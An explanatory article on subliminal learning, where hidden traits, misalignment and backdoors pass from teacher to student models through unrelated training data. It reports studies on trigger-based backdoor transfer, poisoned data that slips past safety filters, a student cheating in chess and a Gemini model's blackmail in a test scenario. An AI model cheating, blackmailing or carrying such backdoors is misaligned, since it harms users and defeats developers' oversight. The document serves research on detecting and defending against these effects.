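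The numbers appear meaningless to a reader, but their statistics differ slightly from those of an ordinary model's numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's answers sharply reduced transfer in a GPT-4.1 model, so the signal there depended more on the order of the numbers.

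### Harmful advice and correct mathematics

Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, meaning models with harmful dispositions. Students inherited the misalignment from filtered numbers, from code and from reasoning traces.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful responses about medicine or sports and using the result as the teacher. The student, the original Llama model, trained on either MATH problems or harmless general requests. Another model then judged the student's answers to medical and sports questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned. The teachers averaged 83.3 percent, and the student before training averaged 6.7 percent.

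| Training prompts | Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation | Matching the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| MATH problems | 25.6 | 24.5 | 31.8 |

A student model gave harmful answers about four times as often after training on a harmful teacher's mathematics solutions. Fine-tuning on mathematics might by itself weaken a model's safety training. OpenThinker3-7B, for example, gave more harmful answers than the Qwen model it started from. But when Askin and colleagues trained a misaligned student with an aligned teacher, the student's alignment recovered on every kind of data they tried, so the teacher probably accounts for much of the increase in harmful answers.

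On-policy distillation does not protect the student from inheriting misalignment, even though the student writes all the text. In a further test, the team removed misaligned responses from that text before each update. This discarded 15 to 20 percent of the text, but the student still became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

### Skills and hidden triggers

More complex traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3 to 97.6 percent. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the team removed anything that mentioned spelling or counting letters. A second copy of the original model, trained on these answers, reached 44.1 percent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6. Restricting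 training to one type of component in both the teacher and the student raised the student's score to 59.8.

The student could already count letters some of the time. To test a skill it lacked entirely, the team trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned the format of the answers but did no better than always guessing the average. It learned part of the skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. In these experiments, unrelated text strengthened an ability the student already had but did not teach it a new one.

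The same paper reports that students can inherit a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered 23.5 percent of such prompts in French and never answered other prompts in French. In a chess environment where a model can win only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Both results also relied on the teacher's probabilities. The backdoor did transfer through text alone, but more weakly and with fifty times as much data.

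### Why the starting parameters matter

Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect transfer when teacher and student start from the same parameters. The version below is simplified.

Let g be the gradient, at the shared starting point, of a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. A small training step moves the teacher's parameters by Δ_T = −εg. On some unrelated input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, which moves it by Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T. The trait loss of the student then changes by about

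g · Δ_S = −(α/ε) × ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's trait loss falls or stays the same whatever the input, and filtering inputs by their content can't make it rise.

A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Its output on a number task is u − v, and the strength of its trait is 2u + v. The teacher trains only on the trait, and the students train only on the teacher's number output.

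| Model | u, v | Number output | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Student from the shared starting point | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated student before training | 0, −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Unrelated student after training | −0.1, −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Both students match the teacher's number output exactly. The student that shares the teacher's starting point gains a little of the trait, while the unrelated one moves away from it. An unrelated student could also move towards the trait by chance, but the argument gives no reason to expect this.

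The proof covers a single small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student copied only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In about 78 percent of steps, the update that improved imitation also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before.

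In language models, the trait can often be described by a single direction in the model's internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction. Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a shift in nearly the same direction, and removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. But a single direction doesn't fully explain every trait. For letter counting, the best direction Dubiński and colleagues could find scored below their best student and failed completely on counts larger than those in training.

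### Teachers from other model families

If transfer depends on shared parameters, a teacher from another family should be safer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues also found none when they trained an Nvidia Nemotron model on answers from the letter-counting Qwen teacher. The Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for the control. Training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 percent.

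Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions. They tested many pairs of small models that differed in their initial random parameters, the order of their pre-training data, or their size and architecture. The table shows how often a student trained on number lists ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain in those cases.

| Difference between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
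|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both of these | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 or 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Far more runs beat every control than would by chance, so transfer between unrelated models is real, but it is usually weak. The strongest cases came from long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

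On-policy distillation passed a preference for an animal from one model to a different one more easily, doing so in 26 of the 30 pairs in one set of tests. In this setup, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, including the animal's name, even if the text never mentions animals. Leaving animal names out of a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens sharply reduced the transfer.

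Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. The student that named wolves 50.4 percent of the time did so only 12.9 percent of the time without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues found transfer with all parameters trained, in a model about forty times smaller, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. It remains unclear how strong the effect is in the large, varied training runs that companies carry out.

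### Limits of a correctness filter

An aligned and a misaligned teacher can both show that 7 × 8 = 56, and a filter that checks only correctness accepts both solutions. Checking the traces for harmful content doesn't solve this either, because a teacher may pass on its misalignment through its choices among equally harmless tokens.

The risk of hidden traits passing to a student depends on how closely it is related to its teacher. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students learned from a teacher built on a different base model, which makes strong subliminal transfer unlikely. But developers often train a student on a related teacher's output, or on its own, because familiar text is easier to learn from, and this is also when hidden traits are most likely to transfer. The specialised teachers in the ExOPD experiments, for instance, were copies of the student with further training.

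Unwanted behaviour has got past filters in practice. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined two faults in a version of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning: confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both largely to the teacher that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed the faults, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. Mild examples of the behaviour could have slipped through the filter, so this is not necessarily subliminal learning.

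Filters can also miss data designed to cause harm. In October, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In November, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

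A developer therefore needs to test the models as well as the data. Comparing the trained student with a control that learned from an unaltered teacher would show whether a suspected trait came from the teacher, but only if the developer knows which trait to look for. Testing the teacher is of limited help, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preference scores could pass on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how the documents they were trained on expressed it.

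### Loss of variety

Students can also inherit a narrower range of solutions than people would write. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each new model trains on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and after enough rounds the output bears little resemblance to the original data, an effect known as model collapse.

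In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse results from discarding the original data. When they added each round of model output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, the models no longer collapsed.

A simple calculation shows why replacing old solutions reduces variety more than adding to them does. Suppose people write 100 solutions using various methods, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies of the methods in its training data. In every round, the latest model writes 100 new solutions for training the next one. Variety is the chance that two solutions drawn at random from a model use different methods. If the new solutions replace the old ones, random sampling removes an average of 1 percent of the remaining variety each round. If they are added to the old ones, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data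 and removes less variety.

| Rounds | Average variety lost when replacing data | Average variety lost when adding data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.6% |

With 800,000 examples instead of 100, the loss from a single round of replacement would be about a ten-thousandth of a percent. Collapse through repeated sampling therefore matters little for one round of distillation. The student also starts from a base model trained on a large body of human text, so that text still influences it.

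A single round of training on a teacher's output can also narrow the range of methods a student sees. If a teacher uses one method 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces the second method's share to 1.2 percent. Keeping only the shortest solution to each problem could remove it altogether. Developers can avoid much of this narrowing by sampling at a higher temperature, keeping several solutions per problem or using more than one teacher.

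The pass@k results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student suggest that distillation doesn't necessarily narrow what a student can do. But they measure the range of problems solved, and a student could solve more problems while using fewer methods. Training on human-written solutions doesn't prevent narrowing either, since the GSM8K model lost coverage after 100 passes over them.

### What human writers pass on

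Human-written demonstrations contain habits, opinions and mistakes, some of which survive checking, as they did in GSM8K. Solutions written by one group of competition students will favour the methods that group learned. Reviewers can at least look for such faults in the text.

The mathematical argument for subliminal learning doesn't apply to human writers, because a person has no parameters in common with the student. Human text should therefore not transmit traits this way, but that is an inference from the theory. Researchers could test it by having two groups of people with different preferences write solutions to the same problems, training a copy of the same student model on each set, and comparing the students' preferences.

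Selecting training data can introduce a trait even without a teacher model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of random numbers that no model had written, and changed students' stated favourite animal just by choosing which numbers counted in the loss. They chose those numbers deliberately, so this doesn't show that ordinary human text has such effects by accident.

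Human-written text also no longer protects the student once a model takes part in the training. In one experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a student on the human-written answers to the MATH problems, with the misaligned teacher supplying only its probabilities for each token. The student gave misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent when the teacher had also written the text. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in paraphrased text too, so a developer who has a model paraphrase or expand expert solutions, as in several experiments above, should check that model for unwanted traits as carefully as any other teacher.
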